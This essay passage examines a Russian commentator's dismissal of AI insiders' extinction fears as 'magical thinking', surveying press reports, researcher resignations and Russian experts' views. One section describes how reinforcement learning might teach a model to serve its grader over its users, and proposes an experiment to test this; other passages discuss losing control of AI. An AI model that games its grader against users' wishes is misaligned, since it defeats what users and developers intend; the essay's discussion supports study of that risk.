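Russian headlines that month give him some support. On 7 September Vesti reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton that losing control of an AI more intelligent than people could lead to human extinction. Two days later the news site Life.ru ran a story about a forecast from inside Anthropic, with a headline that began "It could kill all people".

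Other Russian reports were reassuring. On 14 September German Klimenko, a former adviser to the Russian president on the internet, told Govorit Moskva that humanity was far more likely to burn in a nuclear war than to die because of AI, though he did not rule out death from AI. He added that some developers of atomic weapons had also gone mad and said that nobody should be doing it. The comparison is odd because he considers the weapons they objected to more dangerous than AI.

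The warnings came from people in the industry, not from journalists, although the press made them louder and sometimes cruder. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, published his reasons himself on X. The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, and the *Wall Street Journal* picked it up within hours.

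### What "magical thinking" would mean here

Psychologists generally use "magical thinking" to mean the belief that thoughts, words or rituals can influence events without any causal connection. Someone who refuses to mention a plane crash before a flight, for fear of causing one, is thinking magically.

It is hard to see how this applies to a worried AI tester. In the same quotation, Dushkin says that a worker does have personal responsibility. On the most charitable reading, he may have meant that frightened engineers exaggerate their own part, as if the fate of humanity depended on their code. Some probably do, but a person can fear what a whole industry is doing without feeling personally to blame for it.

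Vesti's article on Hinton contains a more careful psychological explanation, though it concerns weariness with AI rather than fear of it. Elena Shpagina, a psychologist at the Moscow university RTU MIREA, attributes Russians' weariness to "reactance", in which people who feel pushed toward a choice want to do the opposite to regain their autonomy. Unlike Dushkin's label, her explanation includes a mechanism that researchers could test, for instance by varying how hard an app pushes its AI features.

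Even a correct explanation of someone's fear would not show that the fear is mistaken. Judging a belief by its origin is an error philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A bridge inspector may lie awake because of an anxious temperament, but the bridge may still have a crack, and someone has to inspect it to find out.

The same reasoning also helps Dushkin, because a person's fear is not evidence of danger. Some of the warnings from inside the industry consisted of little more than distress. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, as writing, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." An Anthropic researcher named Sharma left the same week, partly to write poetry. The Independent noted that he gave few specifics about the peril he feared and attributed it to a series of connected crises, not just to AI. Taking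 these statements as proof of danger would be the opposite mistake to Dushkin's.

### The reasons insiders gave

Other insiders made claims that people can check or dispute. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He fears that AI will start improving itself, and that companies in a race will not stop to make it safe. He could be wrong about either, but both are claims about causes.

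Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, with no calculation for others to check. It deserves some weight because he studies these systems professionally and because the statement did not obviously benefit his employer.

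About six weeks earlier, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is, but asking a government for specific tools is very different from "horror and nightmare".

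Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote, in a passage that RT translated on 2 December, that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers trained it, how well they can see what it is really doing, and whether they are prepared to restrain it if something goes wrong. These are all questions of engineering or management. Amodei's company sells AI models, so he has a stake in how their risks are described.

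### How researchers could test one worry

Researchers can study whether training has gone wrong without relying on anybody's feelings. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers hope the model will learn to do what users want, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what users want, the model's behaviour looks the same either way.

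A possible experiment would make the two disagree, in three steps:

1. Take versions of one model from different stages of the same training run.
2. Teach each version that its grader wants one thing and its users want another.
3. Compare how often each version sides with the grader.

For example, a hypothetical model might learn that its users prefer short answers but its grader rewards long ones. If it then writes long answers, it is following the grader. If later versions did this more often, that would suggest that more training strengthens the tendency.

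Even a clear result would be modest, since flattering a grader is very different from exterminating people. But it would support the worry that training can give a model aims its developers did not intend, and the opposite result would count against that worry. Instead of calling the worry magical, a critic could engage with it by running such a test or arguing that further training would remove the effect.

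### Other experts in the Russian press

Several Russian specialists who spoke to the press that autumn were as sceptical as Dushkin, but gave reasons. Andrei Masalovich, an information security specialist and retired intelligence officer, told Argumenty i Fakty on 15 September that AI built on present algorithms would pose no threat of extinction for at least ten years. Hubinger's estimate covers the same period, but the two men do not flatly contradict each other, because Masalovich's forecast is only about present algorithms, while Coxon and Hubinger are worried about what comes after them.

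Masalovich, too, sees risks in current systems, which he called "raw" in remarks that RT reported the same day. He said that they could get out of control when people supervise them poorly. He thinks it unrealistic that AI would take over the planet by itself and sees no point in slowing development, but he wants closer control of developers and their products. He also suggested that loud warnings may serve companies that have to explain their results to investors.

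Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University, has taken the sceptical case furthest. On 30 September he told RT that AI had already reached AGI and that superintelligence was the next stage, but that people could not yet hand it full control of complex systems. He said models still made things up, had trouble with critical thinking and could not set themselves tasks. By 1 December he was calling developers' fear of losing control "completely unfounded", again on the grounds that AI has no goals of its own. RT softened this to "poorly founded" in its opening sentence.

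Kugaevskikh's September interview contains a good reply to his December one. He had warned that the more decisions people pass to models, the less they will understand the whole system, until they can no longer take back control in a crisis. People can lose control this way even if the AI has no goals. A model trained by reinforcement learning to score well might also come to serve its grader instead of its users, without being self-aware or choosing its own aims.

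He also suspects that calls for a slowdown are a way to squeeze out competitors. This is a reasonable suspicion about chief executives, whose companies could more easily afford to comply with strict rules than smaller rivals could, though their warnings can still be true. It doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his job.

On 28 October RT quoted Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads the department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics, as saying that the threats were real and that neural networks had already behaved in ways their developers did not expect. So Dushkin's view is common among Russian experts but not universal. He differs from Masalovich and Kugaevskikh in that the published part of his comment makes no claim about what AI can or cannot do. Masalovich offers a time limit and Kugaevskikh a claim about goals, and events could prove either one wrong.

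### What the state can do

Dushkin's main reassurance is that the state will do everything necessary, with the help of technology, to protect national security. He does not say which state or what it would do.

Kuznetsov gives reasons for doubt. He said it is hard to tell what a computing system is for without access to its internal processes, and that some countries could hide the scale of their work even after signing an agreement. Another reason is the British bill to ban the development of superintelligence. More than 130 parliamentarians supported it in September, but Vesti thought it was unlikely to pass because the government did not back it. People can disagree about whether the bill was necessary, so a promise to do "everything necessary" does little to resolve these doubts.

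Governments also need people to tell them what the technology can do. In Britain, these include staff at the AI Security Institute, some of whom were on leave or in counselling. If their worries about the models are well founded, the government needs to hear them.

### His earlier statements and his advice

Dushkin's papers on AGI between 2020 and 2023 are mainly about how a machine could understand and learn, not whether it would be safe, so they don't show whether his view of the danger has changed. They do show that he takes the possibility of very capable machines seriously. In 2020 he argued that a machine could understand language, which makes it harder for him to dismiss fears about AI by saying that it is only a tool, as Kugaevskikh does.

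He was similarly optimistic about technology four weeks before the radio comment, when he told Vesti that robots would not replace people and that societies that master AI would pull ahead. He had also shown concern for people's state of mind before, in 2025, when he and Tikhomirova wrote about the loneliness that leads people to confide in chatbots. He has dismissed one group's explanation of AI's psychological effects as imaginary, but not the effects themselves.

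The most useful part of his comment is his closing advice that companies should give their staff psychological support and regular check-ups. Support makes sense whether or not the fears are justified, and it would help both labellers and testers. But if exhaustion before each release is part of the problem, later release dates might help more than counselling.

Check-ups are riskier because the employer arranges them. An engineer who believes a model is unsafe may also be anxious about it. If the company's psychologist has learned to regard that belief as magical thinking, the engineer has good reason to keep quiet, even after finding a real fault.
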